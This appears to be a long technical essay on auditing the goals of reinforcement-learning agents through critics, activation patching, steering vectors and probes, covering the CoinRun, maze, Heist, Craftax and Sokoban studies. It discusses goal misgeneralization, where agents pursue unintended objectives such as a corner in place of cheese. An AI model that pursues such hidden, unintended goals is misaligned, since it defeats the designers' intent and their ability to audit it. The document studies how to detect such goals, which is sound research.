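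A PPO critic also estimates the return that the current policy will get, which may be far below the best possible return. If the mouse always takes a six-move detour to the cheese, a perfect critic gives its starting square a value of 0.59, although a better mouse could get 0.729. A low value can mean that a state is bad or that the agent handles it badly. The critic learns only from states the agent has visited, so its outputs for other states are guesses. These unvisited states include many of the situations an auditor would construct to tell two goals apart.

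A tree-search planner uses its value function to score positions, which affects its choice of move. A trained PPO agent chooses moves without using its critic, so deleting the critic's output after training would leave every move the same. This is why the CoinRun critic could give its highest values just before the end wall while the actor kept walking through it.

A critic can still encode detailed information about the task. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied a critic in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or a diamond, and plus or minus 0.1 for each unit of health it gains or loses. Naderi and colleagues edited single features of the game state and recorded how the critic's prediction changed.

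Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. If the critic had only associated diamonds with reward, a diamond would have raised its prediction whether or not the agent had the pickaxe. In 95.61% of the tested states, it gave its highest value to the version with both the diamond and the pickaxe, rather than those with only one or neither. Arbitrary outputs would do this about a quarter of the time. The critic also gave a higher value to a ripe plant, which the agent can eat for a reward, than to an unripe one in 99.31% of cases.

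When Naderi and colleagues swapped inventories between early and late stages of an episode, the fuller late-game inventory lowered the critic's prediction at both stages in 89.1% of episode pairs. Each achievement is rewarded only once and the agent has no memory, so a full inventory is a sign that most of the reward has already been collected, not that the agent dislikes owning tools. The Bellman inversion still recovers the reward in such cases. If the value falls from 5 to 4.04 as the agent collects wood for the first time, and the discount is 0.99, the recovered reward is $5-0.99\times4.04\approx1$. An auditor looking for high values would instead have picked the start of the episode, before the agent had achieved anything.

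The same agent ended 69.0% of its episodes by walking into lava. Lava ends an episode without a penalty, whereas starving reduces the reward by 0.1 for every unit of health lost. Just before the agent entered the lava, its food, water or energy was at 2 or below out of 9 in 99.2% of cases, and the critic's prediction was negative in 71.84%. Naderi and colleagues conclude that the agent was avoiding future losses. When they added a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour disappeared, and the agent collected diamonds and ate plants more often.

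Their explanation is plausible because the reward function did favour an early death. The negative predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. If the policy were certain to step into the lava next, the value of that state would be zero. A negative value suggests that the policy might well have done something else, or that the critic was slightly wrong. Such a small error is hard to rule out because nearly all of the critic's late-game predictions are close to zero.

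### Attribution through the value function in CoinRun

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to analyze a critic's internals, and it predates the discovery that CoinRun agents ignore the coin. Hilton and colleagues trained a memoryless network on CoinRun for about 2 billion time steps. The network produced both the value and the move probabilities, so features that affected the value could also affect the moves. The agent failed about one level in 200.

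Their method, attribution, divides the critic's output among the activations of a hidden layer. Let $a$ be the layer's activations and $F$ the function that later layers use to compute the value from them. The attribution to each activation is the corresponding entry of

$$a\odot\int_0^1\nabla F(\alpha a)\,d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In words, the method raises all the activations from zero to their actual levels together and adds up how much each contributes to the value along the way. The contributions sum to $F(a)-F(0)$. Hilton and colleagues then used a factorisation method to reduce the layer's 32 channels to a few groups, and looked at which parts of the game images activated each group most.

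Some groups responded to recognisable objects, including coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left and the edges of platforms. Coins usually raised the predicted value, and enemies lowered it. The attributions also explained some of the critic's mistakes. In one case the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. A Bellman inversion would have turned this jump into a penalty of about 0.03 followed by a reward of about 0.03, although nothing had happened in the game.

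To test their reading, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights so that the next layer could no longer receive a chosen feature. They tested each version on 10,000 levels:

| Version of the agent | Levels failed because of buzzsaws | Because of enemies moving left | Because of enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
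| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits had large effects on the intended hazards and little effect on most other failures. Enemies can change direction, which may account for some of the rise in the last column. But the edits didn't blind the agent completely. When Hilton and colleagues made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. They removed only hazard features, and the same edit to the coin feature would have tested the agent's objective more directly.

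Only the third of the network's five convolutional layers had features that were easy to interpret. Hilton and colleagues noticed that this layer dealt with objects and their positions, which CoinRun's level generator also varies. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, usually become interpretable if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. To test this, they trained agents on different numbers of game levels, and two researchers judged what share of each agent's features were interpretable. The average rose from 20% with 100 training levels to about 84% with 100,000, while success on unseen levels rose from about 63% to 99%. The judgements were subjective, the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen, and Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

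Later work showed that these features had revealed little about the goal. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic of an agent trained on a slightly different version of the game and found that it responded to the end wall but not discernibly to the coin. Hilton and colleagues had already noted the underlying problem, which is that a network can combine features in different ways to reach the same value. If the value should rise by 2% when the end of a level comes into view, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the long wall beside it, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Attribution can show which of these a network does in training levels, but later layers might count a coin only when there is a wall next to it. The background shape that the network mistook for a coin was indeed next to a wall.

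The 100,000 levels varied in almost every respect except the position of the coin, which was the one that mattered for the goal. Shah and colleagues found that training with coins spread over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to go for coins placed anywhere. Varying the layout had made the features interpretable, but the agent learned the intended goal only when the coin's position varied too.

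### Critics designed to be read

Developers can also build a value function so that its parts have names. In reward decomposition, the critic learns a separate value for each component of the reward, and the total is their sum. Successor features go further and separate what the agent expects to happen from how much it counts:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,\psi_i(s,a),\qquad \psi_i(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi_i(s_{t+1})\right]$$

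Here $\phi_i$ measures some feature of a state, $\psi_i$ is the discounted amount of it that the agent will encounter, and $w_i$ is its weight in the reward.

Suppose a mouse can go straight to the cheese in four moves, or step onto a crumb on its first move and reach the cheese in six. The direct route has successor features of 0.729 for cheese and 0 for crumbs, and the detour has about 0.59 and 1. With weights of 1 for cheese and 0.1 for crumbs, the direct route scores higher, at 0.729 to about 0.69. If the crumb's weight is 0.2, the detour scores higher, at about 0.79, so an auditor can see which part of the reward changes the decision.

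*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) uses this design to value footballers' actions, with components for shots, how a team's possession ends, and having the ball in the attacking third of the pitch. According to the paper, changing the weights afterwards shows how sensitive the valuation is but does not predict what players with different priorities would do, because the successor features still describe how the players behaved under the old weights. Successor features also cannot express every goal, since, as Letcher and colleagues note, they cover only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features.

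The names can also be misleading, because they come from the reward function and the critic may have learned something else. In CoinRun, a decomposed critic would have had a single component called "coin", which would have made up the entire value but still responded to the wall. *VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) instead fits the value as a linear or quadratic function of named features of the state. In Taxi-v3, a small game about delivering a passenger, this method identified having the passenger on board as important. But that is a step towards the delivery, so a large weight can belong to either a means or an end.

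A goal-conditioned critic, $Q(s,a,g)$, takes the goal as an explicit input, so one network can serve many goals. The auditor knows where the goal enters the network and can change it, but still needs an experiment to find out whether the agent heads for $g$ or for something the network does not distinguish from $g$.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, ran such experiments on an agent that learns to reach a single goal without any external reward. Its critic represents the goal and each state as vectors, $\psi(g)$ and $\psi(s)$, which are unrelated to the successor features above. Under an assumption about how well training aligns these vectors, Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the policy maximises the discounted sum of $\psi(s)^\top\psi(g)$. The agent's implicit reward is therefore the similarity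 between a state and the goal in the network's representation, and an auditor can calculate it directly from the two vectors, with no inversion.

This reward changes during training. At first, nearly all states look similar to the goal. As the agent explores without finding the goal, the states it has visited come to look less similar to it, which drives the agent towards new ones. Once it has reached the goal, the similarity rises along the successful route. When Bastankhah and colleagues moved a partly trained agent closer to the goal, it went to the nearest region with high similarity, even when a shorter path led directly to the goal.

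They also edited the representation in a maze of four rooms. When they gave a patch of one room the same vector as the goal, the agent visited that room much more often and frequently detoured through the patch on its way to the real goal. When they gave every state in a room the opposite vector, $-\psi(g)$, the agent avoided the room during both training and testing and found other routes. Both edits changed where the agent went by changing which places the network represented as similar to the goal, without changing the goal vector.

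## Finding goals in networks that act without memory or search

A trained policy network outputs only the probability of each move. It has no value estimates from which an auditor could calculate a reward, and usually no input that specifies the goal, so the auditor has to look for the network's objective in its activations and weights. Mini and colleagues did this in 2023 with an agent that navigates mazes and, to their knowledge, were the first to pinpoint a goal representation inside a trained policy network.

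### A mouse with two destinations

Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent for their work on goal misgeneralization. It is one of 15 networks, each with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, that learned on 100,000 generated mazes. At each step, the network receives a picture of the whole maze, including a mouse and a piece of cheese, and either moves the mouse in one of four directions or leaves it in place. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The networks differ in where the cheese could appear during training, from only the top-right square for the first network to anywhere in the top-right 15×15 squares for the last. Mini and colleagues focused on the fifth, which was trained with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares.

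When the researchers put the cheese outside the training region, the mouse went to it in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others. Occasionally it reached neither. To find out whether this was random, they looked at the "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. Each maze has at most one because the mazes have no loops. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region.

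The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression on three features of the maze was right 82.4% of the time on mazes it had not been fitted to. The features were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was larger.

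The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Without it, accuracy drops to 75.9%. In one maze the mouse took a four-square detour to get cheese near the corner, but in another it would not go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner.

The influence of straight-line distance from the decision square is more surprising. The discounted return depends only on the number of steps, so an efficient cheese-seeking agent would not be affected by cheese being close by on the other side of a wall. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness helps to trigger the pursuit of cheese, but the evidence is weaker than for the other two features. Straight-line distance is strongly correlated with the number of steps from the decision square, and dropping it lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%. Among the 13 networks they compared, the coefficient for straight-line distance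 was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one, while the coefficients for the other two features each had the same sign in all 13.

### Channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues built an editor that let them move the cheese around a maze and watch these 32,768 activations change. In channel 55, positive activations appeared where the cheese was and moved with it, while the rest of the channel was mostly negative. They looked through the grids and found ten more channels that followed the cheese. Setting channel 55 to zero slightly weakened the mouse's attraction to the cheese and had no other visible effect.

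Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a network from the same family with different tools. In the early layers they found no single channel that picked out the cheese. But when they grouped the points of the first layer's output by their values in all 64 channels together, the cheese, the mouse, the corners and the straight paths each formed recognisable groups. The network therefore carried information about the cheese at that stage, spread over many channels. Grouping worked badly in the layer that contains channel 55. Mini and colleagues had succeeded there by moving the cheese, but their approach depended on knowing that the cheese was the thing to move.

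A channel that tracks the cheese's location may still have no effect on the mouse's moves. Mini and colleagues tested for an effect using activation patching in 200 mazes. They replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze and checked whether the most likely move at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

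The difference shows that the channels affect the decision largely through the location of the cheese. They also seem to carry some other information, since otherwise copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place should have changed almost nothing, and the figure was 11%. Even if the channels were the network's only source of information about the cheese, the 40% figure should still be below 100%, because cheese in a different place may lie in the same direction from the fork, and the mouse often ignores cheese that is far from the corner.

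Another measure gave a weaker result. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in move probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

They had expected a larger contrast in the first row, but note that the average does not distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at important squares. Most squares in a maze are corridors, where a small change in the probabilities hardly matters, so the test at decision squares is probably more informative. The second row is a useful control because it shows that sensitivity to the cheese's location is not a general property of the layer.

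### Retargeting with one activation

If channel 55 tells later layers where the cheese is, an artificial positive value in it should attract the mouse. The procedure takes four steps:

1. Choose a square in the maze and find the corresponding position in the 16×16 grid.
2. Run the network on the current picture as far as the layer with channel 55.
3. Set the activation at that position to +5.5 and leave the other 32,767 as they are.
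4. Let the network finish its computation, make the move, and repeat for the next picture.

The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the chosen area, but squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. In a discussion of the original post by Mini and colleagues, one of the researchers guessed that editing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes about half the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time.

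For a more careful measurement, they removed the cheese and targeted each square of a maze in turn. They scored each attempt with what they call the normalised path probability,

$$P_{\text{path}}=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}$ are the moves of the only direct route to the target and $t$ is their number. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to the correct moves. On a route of four moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the score is about 0.78. Taking the mean makes short and long routes comparable.

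In 13×13 mazes, editing only channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647. Editing all 11 channels, by setting one activation in each to +1.0, raised it to 0.695. These scores are less impressive than they seem. A mouse that made the correct move with probability 0.647 at each of 20 steps would complete the route without a mistake about once in 6,000 attempts, or about once in 1,400 with a probability of 0.695. But a mouse that takes a wrong turn can still come back, and the averages combine squares that are easy to target with others that are nearly impossible.

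Placing real cheese on the target square produced higher scores than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find. This is likely, but the edit may also poorly reproduce cheese's effect on the 11 channels. Copying those channels from a maze with real cheese on the target square and scoring the result the same way would help separate the two explanations.

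### Steering vectors that work in one direction

Mini and colleagues also edited the whole layer at once. Let $A(m,c,p)$ be the layer's activations for maze $m$ with the cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $p$. The cheese vector is the difference that the cheese makes when the mouse is at its starting square $p_0$:

$$v_{\text{cheese}}=A(m,c,p_0)-A(m,\varnothing,p_0)$$

Here $\varnothing$ means that there is no cheese in the maze. At every later step, they replaced the activations with

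$$A'(m,c,p)=A(m,c,p)+\alpha\,v_{\text{cheese}}.$$

Suppose the layer had only two activations, (3, 1) at the start with cheese and (1, 1) without it. The cheese vector is then (2, 0). Subtracting it at the start, with $\alpha=-1$, gives the activations for a maze without cheese by definition. But if the activations are (4, 2) after the mouse moves, subtracting the same vector gives (2, 2), which a maze without cheese might not produce there. The experiment tests whether the cheese's effect at the start carries over to the rest of the maze.

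In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector greatly reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent, so the cheese vector's effect was not just a result of disturbing the network. A vector from one maze also worked in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first.

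Adding the cheese vector, with $\alpha=+1$, had no effect on the probability of going for the cheese. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that subtracting the vector removes the signal that there is cheese at a particular place, so adding it only repeats a signal the network already has. In many mazes, subtracting the vector produced the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the picture. In a few it did not, so this explanation is approximately right but incomplete.

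The top-right vector shows the opposite pattern. Adding it made the mouse more likely to head for the top-right corner of the maze, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. Mini and colleagues constructed the vector by opening a path to the extreme top-right square of a maze and comparing the activations with those for the original. In the appendix, they subtract the original maze's activations from the modified maze's, which fits the effects they describe, although the formula in the main text has the opposite order.

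The researchers hypothesise that the network tracks the corner's priority and that adding the top-right vector raises it. If so, it is unclear why subtracting the vector doesn't lower it. Perhaps other parts of the network also push the mouse towards the corner, and continue to do so when this one signal is removed. When the researchers added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, so the two edits did not interfere with each other.

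The asymmetries mean that an auditor can conclude little from a steering experiment that has no effect. Anyone who had only added the cheese vector, or only subtracted the top-right vector, could have concluded that the direction was irrelevant to the mouse's behaviour.

### Where the cheese is, or what the mouse is after

A reader of the post by Mini and colleagues asked why they regarded channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only encode where the cheese is. In that case, editing the channel would be like moving the cheese in the picture.

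Much of the evidence fits this objection. Subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and the retargeted mouse sometimes ignores the artificial location just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Another reader pointed out that subtracting the cheese from the pixels would trivially work, and expected subtraction to keep working in later layers while the network was still decoding the image. On this view, the network would start to plan its moves at the layer where subtraction stopped working.

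*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023), a follow-up study of the same network, supports the objection more directly. It found that many channels in the last convolutional layer correspond to one of the four directions. When the cheese is in the top-right 5×5 squares, these channels point along the route to it. When the cheese is elsewhere, they often point along the route to the top-right corner instead. But 11 channels in the middle of the network track the cheese wherever it is. The network can therefore represent the cheese's location correctly and still send the mouse to the corner, so whatever decides between the two destinations must lie partly outside those 11 channels.

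The researchers replied that a motivation has to consist of simpler parts that are not motivations themselves. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a place, normally the location of the cheese, so changing the place counts as changing the motivation. They added that the channels are not interchangeable copies of a location. Editing channel 42, for instance, affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. They think of each channel as a gate to a slightly different computation that encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions.

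The reader accepted that motivations are made of simpler parts but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. If an agent can carry out a task such as putting red balls in a blue basket, a false belief about where a ball is will send it to the wrong place but will not change its task. The researchers agreed and said they cared more about understanding how motivations are built than about this kind of control.

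The reply clarifies the researchers' terms, but an auditor still needs to know which description is right, because they lead to different predictions. Testing an agent that uses the cheese's location for two purposes could show which is right. Suppose a mouse learns to approach cheese when a lamp is on and avoid it when the lamp is off. If the same edit to a channel attracts the mouse when the lamp is on and repels it when the lamp is off, the channel holds a location, and the goal depends on whatever combines that location with the lamp. The original maze doesn't allow this experiment, because the cheese's location is useful there only as a place to go. For now, the objection seems right about most of what the 11 channels do.

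The top-right vector looks like a better candidate for a goal because the corner contains no object to perceive. But the two mazes used to construct the vector differ in whether a path reaches the extreme top right, so adding the vector may make the network respond as if such a path existed.

Mistaking perception for a goal can also lead to wrong predictions about new situations. Langosco and colleagues found that some maze agents seemed to prefer an object of the right colour to one of the right shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. They attribute the apparent preference to the agents learning to detect the target through one colour channel of the image, and found that the choice of channel was arbitrary. An auditor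 who recorded "prefers yellow things" as such an agent's goal could be wrong about any object that has a different colour but looks the same in that channel.

### One objective or many

The dispute over channel 55 is connected to a broader one about what kind of thing a network's goal is. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes one view, which is that agents must develop a general search procedure to cope with varied and unfamiliar problems, and that the goal is whatever specifies the target of that search. If so, the goal has a definite place in the network, and replacing what is stored there would give the agent a new objective without damaging its skills.

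To test this, a researcher trained a small network to pick up keys on a 4×4 grid while avoiding a moving obstacle. The reward alternated between favouring blue keys and favouring purple ones, switching every 15 rounds of data collection. At first the agent needed more than 15 rounds to learn either task. Later it relearned each task within 15 rounds, usually earning a return between 0.9 and 0.95 out of a possible 1 or so. The researcher took this as a sign that the network contains a separate goal component, but had not yet located one.

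The agent would also relearn quickly if it kept its skills in moving and avoiding the obstacle while training adjusted many small preferences for one colour over the other. In either case, the agent's input does not show which colour currently earns the larger reward. Any lasting difference between the blue-seeking and purple-seeking versions must therefore lie in their weights, although it could also show up in their activations.

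Shard theory, which guided the work of Mini and colleagues, instead holds that training by reinforcement produces many smaller tendencies, called shards, each of which becomes active in situations similar to those in which it earned reward. The active shards together determine the network's behaviour. In the maze agent, one shard would favour cheese, most strongly near the corner where the mouse had always found it, and another would favour the corner itself. The researchers had predicted from shard theory that straight-line distance to the cheese would affect the mouse's behaviour even after accounting for the number of steps.

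They also argue from the rewards. If the cheese is always in the top-right square, going to that square earns as much as going to the cheese. But the fifth network's cheese could be on any free square in a 5×5 region, so a policy that always went to the cheese would have earned more in training than one that just went to the corner and often missed it. The network still learned a tendency to go towards the corner, which is hard to explain if training simply selects one goal that maximises the reward.

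The follow-up study, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, found something similar in the last convolutional layer. It describes components that sometimes favour the move towards the cheese and sometimes the move towards the corner, and the mouse makes whichever move has the larger total. A commenter noted that this is essentially the shard-theory picture, and the researcher agreed, though they had not had the theory in mind while writing.

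A single objective could still produce much of the same behaviour. Suppose the mouse seeks only cheese, but its network weighs what is in the picture against a strong expectation, learned in training, that cheese is in the top right. The mouse would then go to the corner more often when the cheese was far from the corner or gave only a weak signal at the decision square. The accurate cheese-tracking channels make this explanation less plausible, though later layers might give those channels little weight. The results of Mini and colleagues are stronger evidence against a single goal pursued efficiently than against a single goal combined with a biased guess about where the cheese is.

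Trim and Grayston tested another single-goal explanation, in which the mouse treats the corner as a stage on the way to the cheese. In one maze, the mouse moved away from the cheese and towards the corner, even though a saliency map, which marks the parts of the picture that most affect the output, showed a strong response near the cheese. But when they started the mouse in the corner, with the cheese at the bottom left, the probability that it would move left towards the cheese was less than 10%, which counts against this explanation. They also checked whether the mouse simply preferred moving up, by giving it a choice between moving up and moving left along the route to the corner. It moved left with a probability of 96%. Each test used a single maze, so the results illustrate the behaviour but don't measure how common it is.

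*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a more thorough search for a single goal representation, in a transformer with about 5 million parameters. Unlike the maze network, this agent has access to a buffer of past observations. It plays Craftax, a Minecraft-like game that rewards a range of achievements, many of which require earlier ones. A researcher trained linear probes to predict which achievement the agent would complete next, which items it would gather and craft next, and which square it would interact with. The probes were highly accurate, but so were probes trained on the game state that the network receives as input. For example, an agent that has a pickaxe and is next to iron is likely to mine it, and a probe can predict this without any information about the agent's goal. Steering the network along the probes' directions also failed to make the agent pursue anything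 else.

Editing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further with a different reward, such as one only for killing cows or only for making torches, then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new task. For the most part, transferring the weights for two tasks together produced an agent that pursued both.

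The weights differed for each task but overlapped more between similar tasks, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons. This looks more like a collection of reflexes that can be strengthened separately than a single place where the goal is stored, and the researcher compares the reflexes to shards. But the method finds weights that can give the agent a new goal after extra training, and these need not be the weights that determined what it pursued before.

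### An agent that collects keys in order

Researchers at the University of Cape Town studied an agent whose targets change within each episode. They trained it on Heist, a game from the same collection as the maze and CoinRun, in which the agent has to reach a gem. In the hardest levels, three locked doors block the way, and the agent has to collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open them. The network has five convolutional layers, a third as many as the maze network, and almost always succeeded after about 800 million training steps.

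To see how the agent represents its targets, they put it at the base of a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. At each step along a single route, they recorded the network's activations with each of the three keys and the gem as the object. The same channels responded to all four. As the agent moved, the average activations of these channels rose and fell together for every object, with correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in a later one, but at a different level for each object. The network seemed to distinguish its targets by how active these channels were, rather than by using separate channels for each target.

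This led the researchers to try a very crude edit, adding the same number to every activation in the last convolutional layer. They built a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, so the agent could take any object first. Without the edit, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time, as it had been trained to do. Adding 4.8 made it go for the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key first 52% of the time. With either edit, the agent could still find its way around.

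The right edit was hard to predict. In an earlier layer, adding 0.3 made the agent go for the red key 75% of the time, although in the last layer the red key had required subtraction. The gem was easiest to target from the first layer, where the best offset drew the agent to it half the time, compared with 3% in the last layer. An auditor could find these settings by trying many values, but could not have determined them by inspecting the activations.

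The activations over whole episodes suggest why an offset can change the target. In several channels, strongly negative values covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. After it collected a key, the values around that key's location rose to nearly zero. One channel's average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. Adding a constant early in the episode may therefore imitate a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This does not explain why a negative offset leads to the red key, and the researchers say they are unsure of the reason.

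They tested the idea by zeroing the activations in three arms of the cross, which made the agent go to the remaining arm every time. When they shuffled the objects, the agent avoided the zeroed arms regardless of what was in them. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. The edit therefore changed which places the agent would visit, but did not show what it was looking for there.

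The researchers describe the negative values both as suppressing targets that the agent should leave for later and as marking places worth visiting. These descriptions are difficult to reconcile, and the second fits the experiment better. If the values suppressed targets, setting them to zero should have made an arm more attractive, but the agent stayed away.

They also trained linear probes to read the current target, and the direction of the next move, from each layer:

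| Layer, in order of computation | Direction of move | Current target |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| conv2a | 42.7% | 96.6% |
| conv3a | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| conv4a | 51.7% | 97.6% |
| fc1 | 62.9% | 87.5% |
| fc2 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| fc3 | 21.1% | 20.4% |

The researchers interpret this as two stages, in which the convolutional layers (conv) identify the target and the fully connected layers (fc) turn it into a direction. The table fits that description, but the 99.3% is less remarkable than it looks because the order of the keys is fixed, so anyone who can see which keys are left knows which one comes next. The Craftax study shows why the probes need to be compared with probes on the raw picture, and the Cape Town researchers report no such comparison. The 20% score in the first row is also odd, because some individual channels of that layer identified a particular key more than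 90% of the time, and a probe on the whole layer has access to those channels. The low score probably reflects how the probe learned more than what the layer contains.

Each target might still have had its own representation, with the network packing several of them into the same channels. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures. The researchers trained five on each of two layers, with four times as many entries as the layer had channels. The agent performed about as well on the reconstructed activations as it had before, but the entries behaved much like the original channels. A single entry could redirect the agent to several objects, depending on the value they set it to. A larger autoencoder, or one trained differently, might still find separate features for the keys.

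Most of the Heist results come from a single checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. The pattern of negative values also appeared at other checkpoints, but the roles of particular channels changed. The researchers tested only one game and one small network, and they say a larger network might solve the same task differently.

### Edits outside the normal range

Adding 4.8 to every activation in a layer puts the network in a state it never reaches in normal play. The later layers still turn this state into a move, but training never shaped their response to it. The edit therefore shows that the network can be made to choose the green key, but it provides much less evidence about how the network normally chooses.

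The Cape Town researchers saw this problem clearly in another experiment, in which they set one channel, or one entry of an autoencoder, to a chosen value at one place in the maze. Most of the edits that redirected the agent needed values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of activations in normal play. The researchers consider the experiment with zeroed arms stronger causal evidence because zero is within the normal range.

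Activations can each be within their normal range but form an abnormal combination. In ordinary episodes, the values around a key rise to nearly zero after the agent has taken it. Setting the activations in an arm to zero while the key is still there gives later layers a combination they have probably never received. Activation patching has a milder version of the same problem. Every copied value comes from a real maze, but the 11 cheese channels then hold values from one maze while the other 117 hold values from another.

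Mini and colleagues chose the value of +5.5 for channel 55 by trying different strengths on one maze, so it may not be a value that cheese normally produces. But patching in activations from real mazes also changed the mouse's decisions, so the retargeting was probably not just an artefact of an extreme value. They were surprised that the mouse could still navigate after they added and subtracted whole vectors, since the network had never learned to cope with such changes.

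An auditor can reduce the risk by recording the range of each activation in ordinary episodes and starting with edits within that range. A gradual change in behaviour as the edit grows from a normal size is better evidence than a sudden change at an extreme value. The auditor also needs random edits of the same size as a control, because in a network with only a few possible destinations, a disturbance may send the agent to a new one by accident.

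### Searching for a goal channel

An auditor who applied the maze procedure to the Heist agent would move a key around and look for channels whose activations follow it. The auditor might well find a channel that responds to the blue key, and setting it to zero might make the agent miss the key. But the same channel would respond to the green key, the red key and the gem, so calling it the blue-key channel would be a mistake. Removing it to stop the agent from seeking blue keys could disrupt its pursuit of the other keys and the gem.

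To avoid this, the auditor has to vary both which object is at a location and where each object is, and to follow the activations through whole episodes. When the Heist agent changes target, the activation levels of shared channels shift, which can't be seen in a single snapshot. Editing a group of channels is also more informative than editing one. In the maze agent, editing 11 channels steered the mouse better than editing channel 55 alone, and real cheese steered it better still.

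The Cape Town researchers suggest that networks with one target may develop dedicated channels, while networks with several targets reuse the same ones. This is a guess based on two agents. The networks also differ in depth, game and amount of training, any of which could explain the difference in channel use. Training shallow and deep networks on both games would test this directly.

Even in the maze agent, the dedicated channels represented the goal the designers intended, the cheese. Mini and colleagues found no channels for the unintended goal, the corner. They could use a steering vector to make the mouse favour the corner more strongly only because they already knew from its behaviour that it tended to go there, and could build a pair of mazes that differed in that respect. An auditor who started with the reward function and searched for a representation of cheese would have found channel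 55 and confirmed with patching that it affects the mouse's decisions, but would not have learned about the corner.

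## Finding goals and plans in a recurrent network

Unlike the maze and Heist agents, a recurrent network has memory. A plan stored there gives an auditor more to examine, but the auditor could mistake it for a goal. Researchers have analyzed the internals of one such network, an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, in unusual detail.

### Sokoban and the DRC agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Moving into a box pushes it one square, and the player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies are 10×10 grids with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The agent receives 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.1 at every step.

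*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent's architecture, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its memory is a stack of grids laid out like the board, and each layer updates a square using that square and its neighbours. DRC(3,3) has three such layers and runs them for three "ticks" before each move. It has no built-in model of the game's rules or search procedure. It learned by ordinary actor-critic training and solved 99% of test levels after a billion steps, while a large network without memory solved 96%.

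Guez and colleagues argued from the agent's behaviour that it plans. It coped with unfamiliar levels, learned from fairly little data, and solved more levels when given extra time before its first move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own copy of the agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) and confirmed the effect of extra time. When they held the agent still for six steps at the start, its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose from 76.6% to 81.3%.

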